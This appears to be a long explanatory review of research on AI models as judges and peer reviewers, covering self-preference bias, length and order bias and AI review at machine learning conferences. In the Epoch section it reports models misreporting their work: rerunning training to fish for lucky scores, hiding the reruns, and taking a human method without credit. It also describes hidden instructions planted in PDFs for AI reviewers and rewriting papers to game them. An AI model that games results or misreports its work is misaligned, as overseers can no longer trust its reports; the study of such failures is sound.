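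One can argue for either result. Models tend to write in an orderly way, which could make the main points easy to find. But a model that expands a short request has to add material, and the recipient's model can't tell which sentences came from the sender. In Tratt's example, an employee named Bob needs a new computer. Suppose his prompt mentioned only that his screen flickers, and his model added three paragraphs on productivity and security. His manager might then get a one-sentence summary saying that Bob wants a new computer to improve security. The summary would pass the sentence-by-sentence check because that argument is in the email, even though Bob never made it.

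A proper test would therefore start from the prompt. Researchers could collect short messages from real senders, have a person and a model each expand them to the same length, and then have several models summarise both versions. They would count how many of the sender's points appeared in each summary, and how many points appeared that the sender had never made. These counts would show how much of the sender's meaning was lost between the original message and the summary.

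## Whether models judge model-written text fairly

Before researchers can call a model judge unfair, they have to decide what grade a fair judge would have given, because they can't check a grade against a source text as they can a summary. They have decided this in different ways, which explains much of the disagreement about whether models favour their own text.

### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is how much more often a judge picks its own model's text than a fair judge would. If two texts are equally good, a fair judge has no reason to pick one more often than the other. If one is better, a fair judge picks that one, even when it is the judge's own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the general case as

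Bias = SP − Acc

SP is the average probability that the judge votes for its own text over a rival's. Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's text is better, according to an answer key or other judges.

Suppose a newspaper has models A and B each summarise 100 council reports, then has each compare its own summaries with a third model's. A's summaries are better in 80 cases, and A picks its own 84 times, a bias of 4 percentage points. B's are better in 30 cases, and B picks its own 50 times, a bias of 20 percentage points. An editor who looked only at how often each model picked its own summaries would wrongly conclude that A was biased and B was not.

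Bias combines two kinds of mistake:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × U − Acc × (1 − R)

U is how often the judge picks its own text when it is worse, and R is how often it picks its own text when it is better. Say judge A picked its own summary in 8 of the 20 cases where it was worse and 76 of the 80 where it was better. Then U is 0.4 and R is 0.95. A wrongly picked its own summary in 8 of the 100 cases and wrongly rejected it in 4, so the bias is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04. Because the two mistakes offset each other, a judge that often made both could have a bias of zero and still be useless. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on U.

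### Vanity or ignorance

Zheng and colleagues raised the possibility of self-preference in 2023. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng studied it more closely in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had models summarise news articles and then judge their own summaries against others. The models favoured their own summaries, and the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. If recognition causes the preference, hiding the author's name won't make a judge fair, because the judge can still recognise its own style.

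Roytburg and colleagues object that such tests can't distinguish a judge that favours its own answers from one that is mistaken about which answer is right. Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, another model answers Canberra, and the first model then judges both answers. It picks Sydney with a probability of 0.70. This looks like self-preference, but the model might pick Sydney whoever had written it.

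To find out, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's losing answer with a losing answer from another model and measure the difference:

self-preference = s(own losing text) − s(another model's losing text)

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the text. If the judge votes for the other model's "Sydney" with probability 0.65, only 0.05 of its apparent self-preference comes from the answer being its own.

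They reran four earlier experiments with this control, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Almost none of the measured self-preference remained in mathematics, but about a third remained in a test of truthfulness.

The results for news summaries changed most. GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries 47% to 49% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. It was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for them than for other models' worse summaries. These figures come from only 59 summaries from one collection of articles and 104 from another, and GPT-5 judged which were worse.

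Some larger models still favoured their own answers. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B remained 19 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for other models'. Earlier work had recommended asking judges to reason before voting, but this didn't reliably help, and some Qwen models favoured their own answers more when they reasoned first.

The control matches two answers that both lost, but one may have lost more badly than the other, so a judge could prefer its own answer because it was better. This probably doesn't explain the main finding, because Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer, or only models of similar ability. However, most of the models they tested date from 2024.

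### Comparing equally good answers

Another approach compares only texts of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

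Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Self-preference is

β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is the share of pairs in which the model picked its own answer both times. For ρ₀, the researchers used pairs in which neither answer came from the judge. They designated one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the judge picked it both times.

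| Judge | Picked its own answer both times (ρ) | Picked another model's target answer both times (ρ₀) | Self-preference (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. So someone whose email assistant runs on Claude can't assume it will favour emails that Claude wrote. More capable models weren't reliably fairer.

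The small Llama model's result of zero doesn't mean it is fair, because it apparently had no stable preference for any answer, its own included. The target was no better than the other answer, so a judge that kept to its choices would pick the target both times in about half the pairs. Llama did so in fewer than one pair in a hundred.

Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting ρ₀ also removes a judge's general preferences, such as favouring long answers, but it seems to remove them only partly. If LongCat favours long answers and also writes them, it will pick its own answers more often than it picks an average answer by another model, even if it has no preference for its own text as such. The judgement is still biased, but the remedy would be to correct for length, since hiding the author would not help.

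This study uses a pair of models as its fair judge, and their scores agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66). Three human experts also sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, in a sample that favoured close calls. The experts and the automatic method agreed on whether two answers were equally good for 79.8% of pairs. Cost helps to explain why researchers rely on models. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for the models' scores and estimate that human scores would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

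They also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won at least three of these comparisons won overall. Judging each quality separately may limit how much a familiar style affects the result. The method reduced the bias of the most biased models by 31.5% on average. At that rate, a judge's 20-point bias towards its own answers would fall to about 14 points.

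### Blind judging and labels

A model's style is hard to separate from the quality of its prose, so *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used no model-written prose. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given the same 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters. Each model chose the 20 it judged most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. All ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

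Several judges scored their own selections higher than other models' selections, Kimi K2.6 by 1.09 points and GPT-5.5 by 0.86, though Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. Kimi's higher scores for its own selections may not be favouritism, because nearly every judge placed them among the best.

When Chae and colleagues then adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were, the average advantage that judges gave themselves shrank to 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 points when they also excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their scores for each quality on two neighbouring points of the scale. A judge that gives almost everything similar scores can seem to favour its own weak work because it doesn't mark that work down as the other judges do.

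A second analysis supports the conclusion without excluding any judges, which can look like choosing the result. It allowed each of the ten judges its own degree of self-preference and found no significant self-preference on average, although the judges differed a good deal from one another.

This result doesn't show that blind judges treat model-written emails fairly. One explanation of self-preference is that judges like wording they find predictable, and here every model had chosen from the same ready-made sentences. Chae and colleagues think familiarity should have had an effect anyway, because each model's selections were distinctive. A simple classifier matched 50.7% of the selections to the right model, compared with 10% expected by chance. But even distinctive selections of ready-made sentences are a poor substitute for prose the models wrote themselves.

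The second experiment added labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs, each containing one of the judge's own selections and one of another model's that the judge had scored nearly the same. They then told the judge, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own" or came from "another language model". Calling a selection the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with calling it another model's. The selection's true source changed the score by a negligible 0.02 points.

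All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled "your own" than to work labelled as another model's. Compared with their earlier scores without labels, six judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the scores of work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's more.

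The effect also appeared in a smaller test on research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. On a 10-point scale, the "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

Labels can also identify the writer as a person or a machine. In earlier work that Chae and colleagues review, judges most preferred text credited to an expert, then to a human, then to a language model, and last to an unknown author. A forum that labels AI-written posts for its human readers should probably hide those labels from any model that ranks the posts. Removing a label is easy, but it won't work when a model reviews its own draft in the conversation where it wrote it, because the conversation shows who the writer was.

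### Model-written and human-written descriptions

People who write their own letters have a different worry, that an AI reader may favour any model's text over theirs. Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI–AI bias*, using a design inspired by studies of hiring discrimination. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several models with downloadable weights to choose between two consumer products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models consistently tended to choose the option that a model had described.

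A shopper who asks an assistant to choose a kettle wants the better kettle, however well its description is written, so equal quality here means equally good products. The models may have written better descriptions, but an assistant that is swayed by the writing makes a mistake even if it judges the writing correctly. It also puts sellers who write their own descriptions at a disadvantage.

This appears to conflict with the finding that judges prefer text labelled as human-written to text labelled as model-written. Both can be true, because a judge may favour the style of model-written text but still mark a text down when it is labelled as model-written. However, the experiments used different tasks and mostly older models, so the two effects may not cancel out.

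Related models can also favour one another. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that can read images write one-sentence captions for 4,500 pictures. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions. The researchers adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were, and found that all 12 models rated their own captions more highly than the other judges did. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 0.80 out of 1, while GPT-4o gave them 0.69.

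Some models also favoured captions written by other models in the same family, possibly because they shared components and training material. Using a different model as the judge may therefore not be enough to avoid bias if it comes from the same family as the writer. Koyama and colleagues reduced the bias by combining the scores of several judges. However, they treated the other judges' scores as the fair reference, and a model that disagrees with all of them about its own captions could occasionally be right.

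### Length and order

Other biases don't depend on who wrote the text. Zheng and colleagues described verbosity bias, in which a judge prefers a longer answer even though the extra words add nothing. A recipient who uses such a judge gives senders a reason to pad their messages. If an employer uses one to rank requests for new computers, an employee who sends one clear sentence may lose to a colleague whose model has turned the same sentence into four paragraphs.

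The order of the texts also still affects models' judgments. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons between other models' equally good answers, a judge that ignored order would have picked the target answer in both orders in about 50% of pairs. LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fairly close, at 43% and 42%, but DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 10.5%. Order matters most when two answers are equally good, so these figures overstate its effect on clearly unequal texts. Some low figures may also come from judges that failed to give a usable answer.

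Judging each pair in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues do, shows whether the order affects the verdict. A preference for longer texts is harder to correct, because cutting two texts to the same length changes what they say. A rubric that awards points for particular facts reduces the effect of padding on the score.

### Better human work

A judge's bias does more harm when the rival text is clearly better. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 such tasks in October 2026. People graded the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that only a score of 100% means Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. The top models, Claude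 Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. Hong and colleagues give an example from October in which a person did clearly better work. Epoch showed Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style and asked for a new graphic. The model included too much information, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple chart.

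These scores measure how well the models did the work, not how well they would judge it. But a model that overcrowds a chart may also fail to rate a simpler one as better. If Fable 5.1 were asked to choose and picked its own chart over the designer's, it would rank the better work lower, but that alone wouldn't show that it did so *because* the chart was its own. The control that Roytburg and colleagues use could separate self-preference from poor judgment. Epoch could ask Fable 5.1 to compare the designer's chart with an equally cluttered one from another model. If it preferred the cluttered chart again, poor judgment would be the more likely cause.

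### What the text doesn't show

Even an unbiased judge can be wrong if it sees only the finished text. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch's test of whether models could invent a new method for training language models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, but no internet access. The researchers compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, while Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

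The models' reports would have given a reader a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If a method does nothing and its test score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be, on average, about 1.5 points above the true score. A reader who sees only that best score can't tell it from a real improvement.

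In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye found these problems by checking the results and the models' transcripts. They say it is unclear how much of this was cheating and how much was confusion.

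Another test used the newer GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the human method. Astra based its method on a partial copy of the human one and got the highest score, but didn't mention the source. The transcript showed that it had searched the starting code for the human method's abbreviation.

A report can also mislead when its author has misunderstood the result. In one of the October tasks that Hong and colleagues describe, Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful judge might question so many empty answers, but would need to see the experiment's settings to be sure of the cause.

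An AI reader that receives the logs, code and settings along with the report can look for such problems. Reading this extra material takes much more computation than reading the report, and the sender has to be willing to share it.

### Text that a program can check

Readers of some texts don't have to rely on anyone's judgment of the argument. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If a model wrote such a proof with 17 million lines, one person reading a line every two seconds would need more than four years of full-time work to read it.

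Readers could still rely on the proof without trusting the model. The checking program accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from definitions, axioms and results already proved. A familiar style, a confident tone or greater length makes no difference to the result. People would still have to check that the final theorem is the one intended, but its statement and definitions are usually a tiny part of the whole text.

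According to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026), Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, so the new proof mainly saves them from having to trust a long written argument.

A program can check only small parts of most text. If a landlord's model writes to a tenant about repairs, a program can add up the charges and confirm that the lease has a clause 14, but it can't tell whether an inspector really visited on Tuesday. A program can check more of a research report, though not all of it. If the report describes a new training method, a program can repeat the training with different random numbers and average the scores. This would have taken more computing, but it would have exposed the gains that Fable 5 got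 from lucky runs. It wouldn't have shown that Astra took its idea from somebody else.

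## AI reviewers and AI-written papers at scientific conferences

The largest real test of AI reading is scientific peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference decides whether to accept them. Machine learning conferences do most of what journals do in other fields. Three or four reviewers usually read each submission, and each reviewer writes a report and scores the paper. A more senior researcher, called an area chair, weighs the reports and recommends a decision.

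Submissions have grown faster than the supply of reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Many reviewers now use language models, with or without permission, and so do many authors. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). An AI-text detector had labelled 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as AI-generated. Each review included a score, which researchers can compare with other reviewers' scores and with the conference's decision.

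### How AI scores compare with human ones

A detector can't show how a reviewer arrived at a score, since the reviewer may choose the score and have a model write the report. Baumann and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers from scratch. The models' scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores but 0.49 with each other (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The models also gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 out of 10 for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers.

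Generosity alone would do little harm, because a conference can simply take the highest-scoring papers. A better test is whether the papers it accepts have higher scores than the ones it rejects. The usual measure is called AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random. AUC is the probability that the accepted paper has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

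AUC = P(s_accepted > s_rejected) + ½ P(s_accepted = s_rejected)

If every accepted paper outscores every rejected one, AUC is 1. If the scores are random, it is about 0.5. Suppose two accepted papers scored 7 and 5, and three rejected papers scored 6, 4 and 3. There are six ways to pair an accepted paper with a rejected one, and the accepted paper has the higher score in five of them, so AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Adding three points to every score would not change the AUC.

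At ICLR 2026, 8,015 papers had at least one human and one AI-generated review. For these papers, Baumann and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.822 for the average human score and 0.710 for the average AI score.

The comparison favours the human reviewers in two ways. Area chairs had read the reviews before deciding, so the scores influenced the decisions they were supposed to predict. Only about a fifth of reviews were AI-generated, so a paper's average human score usually combined more reviews, which made it less noisy and more influential. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, compared single reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 instead of averages. Ratings in human reviews agreed with the final decision 77.7% of the time, against 73.8% for reviews that showed signs of AI help. Area chairs may also have discounted reviews that looked AI-written, whether or not the scores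 were sound.

Other tests have found quite different correlations. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5's scores correlated 0.62 with average human scores on 50 ICLR 2026 papers, while scores from two models with downloadable weights, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, barely correlated with them. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 for three newer models, but used 100 papers with no borderline cases, which made good and bad papers easier to tell apart. Some of the variation is probably chance. With 60 papers, a measured correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. The instructions may also matter. Fichtl and colleagues had the models fill in ICLR's form one field at a time, while Baumann and colleagues asked for the whole review at once.

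### Why agreement between AI reviewers adds little

An area chair has good reason to believe four people who independently find the same gap in a proof, but less reason to believe four similar models, because the models may all have made the same mistake. Human reviewers are biased too, but Baumann and colleagues argue that the biases differ from one reviewer to another, so averaging the scores cancels some of them out.

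The size of this effect depends on how strongly the reviewers' errors are related. Suppose each of k reviewers makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ. The error in their average score then has variance

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

which is the same as for an average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With unrelated errors, four reviewers count as four. If ρ is 0.4, four reviewers count as 1.8 and twenty count as 2.3. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 2.5, so a conference could add a hundred such reviewers and still not have the equivalent of three independent ones.

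Two good reviewers should agree about which papers are good, so the correlation of 0.49 between AI scores isn't itself a measure of shared error. But if quality were the only thing the models' scores had in common, each model's scores would have a correlation of about 0.7 with quality, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The correlation between AI and human scores is only 0.15, so human scores would then need a correlation of about 0.2 with quality. Unless human reviewing is that poor, the models' scores must have something in common besides quality.

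Human reviewing may be poor. Baumann and colleagues cite experiments at the NeurIPS conference suggesting that about half of the accepted papers would have had a different outcome with different reviewers. They also point out that nobody has a true measure of a paper's quality. The AI reviewers could therefore be agreeing about something real that people miss, but it's impossible to tell from the scores alone.

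AI reviews are also more alike than human ones. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar two reviews are in meaning and wording. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882 when written by AI and 0.811 when written by people. GPT-5.1's reviews were more alike even across unrelated papers, scoring 0.646 against 0.470 for people. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. Using the same prompt every time probably caused some of this similarity. Among the real ICLR reviews, the difference was much smaller (0.486 for AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the others).

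AI reviewers from different companies can also disagree sharply. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, had six AI reviewers rate 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. The rank correlations between reviewers, which compare how they order the papers, ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 96% of the papers a weak accept or better, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rated only 7% that highly. Combining different models may therefore give more independent judgments than asking one model several times, but low agreement can also mean that some models' ratings are close to random. A conference that used only one of these reviewers would need to set its own cut-off, because none of the six came close to ICLR's usual acceptance rate of about 27%.

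### Rewriting a paper to please an AI reviewer

When reviewers share preferences, authors can tailor their papers to those preferences. Baumann and colleagues call it *paper laundering* when a model rewrites a paper to get a higher score from AI reviewers without changing the science. They gave a model each of 60 papers with an AI review of it, and asked for a version that would score higher. Nobody ran new experiments or checked the new text. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

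An increase of that size matters mainly for borderline papers. If one of a paper's four reviewers copies an AI score, the extra 0.45 points raise the paper's average by only 0.11. The paper would gain the full 0.45 points if AI reviewers made the decision.

Baumann and colleagues argue that such rewriting mostly changed the papers' style, for example with more cautious words like "may" and more emphatic ones like "robust". Where it changed more than style, the model had mostly invented interpretations that the experiments didn't support. This is their reply to the defence that a clearer paper deserves a higher score, but they relied on their own analysis of the text and didn't ask people to score the papers again.

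Li and colleagues found some real improvement in a similar test. They had a model revise 22 papers in response to AI reviews, and people then checked whether the revisions had dealt with the criticisms that no longer appeared in later reviews. Rewriting could in principle have answered 174 of these criticisms, and the revisions dealt with 81 of them. An AI reviewer's score can therefore rise because the model clarified a method or because it made up an explanation, and an area chair can't tell which from the score alone.

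Some authors go further and hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which conferences forbid. Baumann and colleagues say laundering breaks no current rule, because authors may use AI to improve their writing, though they are still responsible for anything the model invents. Laundering also raised the average similarity of the papers' abstracts and introductions from 0.497 to 0.529. If many authors laundered their papers, AI reviewers would influence how researchers write as well as which papers conferences accept.

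### Whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers

Experiments on self-preference suggest that some models favour model-written text, so an AI-written paper might have an advantage with an AI reviewer. To test this by simulation, Li and colleagues collected 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics and had DeepSeek models write a matching paper from the keywords of each. All three AI reviewers gave the AI-written papers higher average scores, by 0.33 points out of 10 for GPT-5.5, 0.17 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a cut-off score of 6, Gemini would have accepted 71% of the AI-written papers and 47% of the human ones.

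Li and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the AI reviewers on the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead. Annotators with graduate training in computer science, who didn't know who had written what, preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3%. With two annotators for each pair, that is 17 judgments against 10, with three ties, a difference that could easily happen by chance. Because these were the pairs in which the AI reviewers were most likely to have overrated the AI-written paper, the result can't show how often the AI reviewers would disagree with people across all 100 pairs.

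The 100 AI-written papers also reported results from experiments that no one had run, and reviewers had no way to see this. To save money, the simulation had a model predict the results and limited the improvements to those reported in the matching human papers. Anyone who knew this would have rejected all the papers, however well written they were.

Sharma and colleagues looked for the same favouritism in real reviews. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each paper and review at ICLR 2024 and 2025 came from a model, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the share was above 15%. At first, the average ratings seem to show that AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers:

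| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted papers appear to gain an extra 0.38 points from an AI-assisted review, and the estimate hardly changes when adjusted for research area. The extra points may reflect differences in paper quality. Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviewers were lenient towards weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones.

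AI-assisted reviewers can seem to favour AI-assisted papers only because they are more lenient towards weak papers and more AI-assisted papers are weak. Suppose these reviewers add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to a strong one. If 80% of AI-assisted papers and 40% of human-written papers are weak, the average bonus is 0.4 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.2 for human-written ones, even though the reviewers treat equally weak papers the same way.

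Sharma and colleagues therefore compared human and AI-assisted reviews of the same paper for 10,945 papers. The extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers fell to 0.096 points. When they repeated the comparison within four bands of paper quality, they found no statistically significant favouritism in any band. The top band had only 29 AI-assisted papers and the bottom band 173, so they could have missed a modest bias. A different analysis of ratings across papers still found some favouritism towards papers of middling quality.

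The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Li and colleagues tested papers written entirely by models and scores that no person had adjusted, while Sharma and colleagues studied real papers with some AI wording, and reviewers who could ignore a model's opinion. When Sharma's team had the older GPT-4o review papers on its own, it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. *Gen-Review* (Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025), which used models of the same period to generate 81,850 reviews, likewise found that the ratings matched the conference's decisions only for accepted papers.

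AI reviewers may also favour some subjects over others. Li and colleagues paired papers about the risks or failures of AI models with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same scores from human reviewers. All three AI reviewers scored the papers about risks or failures lower, by 0.31 to 0.48 points. Li and colleagues suspect that models learn in training to prefer positive answers. A conference that relied on such reviewers could publish fewer papers about the risks and failures of AI models.

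### Reviews that advise without scoring

The most favourable evidence comes from AAAI-26, a general AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. The AI reviews contained comments but no scores or recommendations, and every paper still had at least two human reviewers.

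The system did more than respond to a single prompt. It went through each paper in five stages:

1. the problem the paper addresses and its overall argument
2. how clearly it presents the work
3. whether the experiments are good enough
4. whether the mathematics and algorithms are correct
5. how much the work adds to earlier research

The model could search the web for related papers and run code to check calculations. It then wrote a draft, criticised it and revised it.

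Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one human or AI review. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors (by 0.67), raising points they hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the research design (0.49). They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues (0.38), contain technical errors (0.22) and make unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The most common complaint in written comments about the trial was that the AI reviews misjudged how new or important a paper was.

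Responding was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Authors also had a reason to prefer the AI review, since only human reviewers could recommend rejection. The preference was stronger among authors, but committee members shared it. Among committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed something a person would probably have caught, and 46.6% agreed that it had found something a person would have struggled to catch. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their view of the paper.

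Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 faults in published papers, one at a time. The full system found 64% of them, while the same kind of model with a single prompt found 43%. The full system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on false or misleading claims about significance (45%), which fits the complaints in the survey. The test didn't measure false alarms. Baumann and colleagues cite false-alarm rates as high as 35% for current error-detection tools, which would leave authors and area chairs with many mistaken objections to check.

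Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, while human reviews averaged 454. GPT-5 raised 52% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had collectively identified, whereas a single human reviewer raised 27% of those identified by the others. Most of this advantage disappeared when they compared equal numbers of criticisms, so long reviews find more faults partly because they list more possible faults. Such a review can be useful but tiring to read, because the author has to work out which criticisms matter.

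Another conference, Agents4Science, used AI reviewers to select papers for human review. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete papers whose main authors were AI systems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored each paper, and only the 79 with an average score of at least 4 out of 6 went to a human expert.

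The AI reviewers caught some plain mistakes. One noticed that a statistic was 0.0148 in a paper's text but 0.005 in its table, and all three spotted contradictions between another paper's abstract and its contents. But Gemini called one paper "technically flawless" when the human expert suspected that its authors had reported only their best results. Gemini's average score was 4.23, and GPT-5's was 2.30. On the 79 papers the human expert read, Gemini's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 2.73 points and GPT-5's by 0.91. No expert read the other 174, so nobody knows how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

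### Two policies at ICML 2026

Conferences and journals have different rules on how reviewers may use AI. Of the 63 AI conferences that Fichtl and colleagues surveyed in May 2026, 32 allowed some uses, 13 banned AI and 17 had no policy. Only AAAI ran its own AI reviews. Medical journals were stricter, with 28 of 48 banning AI. In 2026, ICLR let authors and reviewers use models but required them to disclose that use and made them responsible for the output.

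ICML 2026 offered two policies on the use of language models in peer review, because some researchers saw AI as a chance to improve reviewing and others saw it as a grave danger (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). The conservative policy banned reviewers from using language models. The permissive policy let them use a model to understand a paper and related work or to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% the permissive one, and the rest accepted either.

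To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the PDF files they sent to reviewers under the conservative policy. A model given the file would read an instruction to include in its answer two phrases chosen at random from about 170,000. The organisers searched the reviews for the phrases and checked every match by hand. They estimated the chance of any false match among some 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000.

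*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the conference organisers caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers violating the rules on using language models in reviews. The organisers rejected all 497 of these reviewers' submissions, about 2% of the conference's total, without further review.

Most people who broke the rule probably weren't caught, because the phrases could catch only someone who uploaded the file and kept the model's wording. In an anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy told Kim and colleagues that they had used a model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as having a model suggest a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Many blamed their workload or weren't sure what was allowed. The survey left out people the organisers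 had already caught.

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment on the papers whose authors accepted either policy, moving a random tenth of them to the conservative one. ICML accepted 27.0% of the 1,686 papers they moved and 26.5% of the others. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better.

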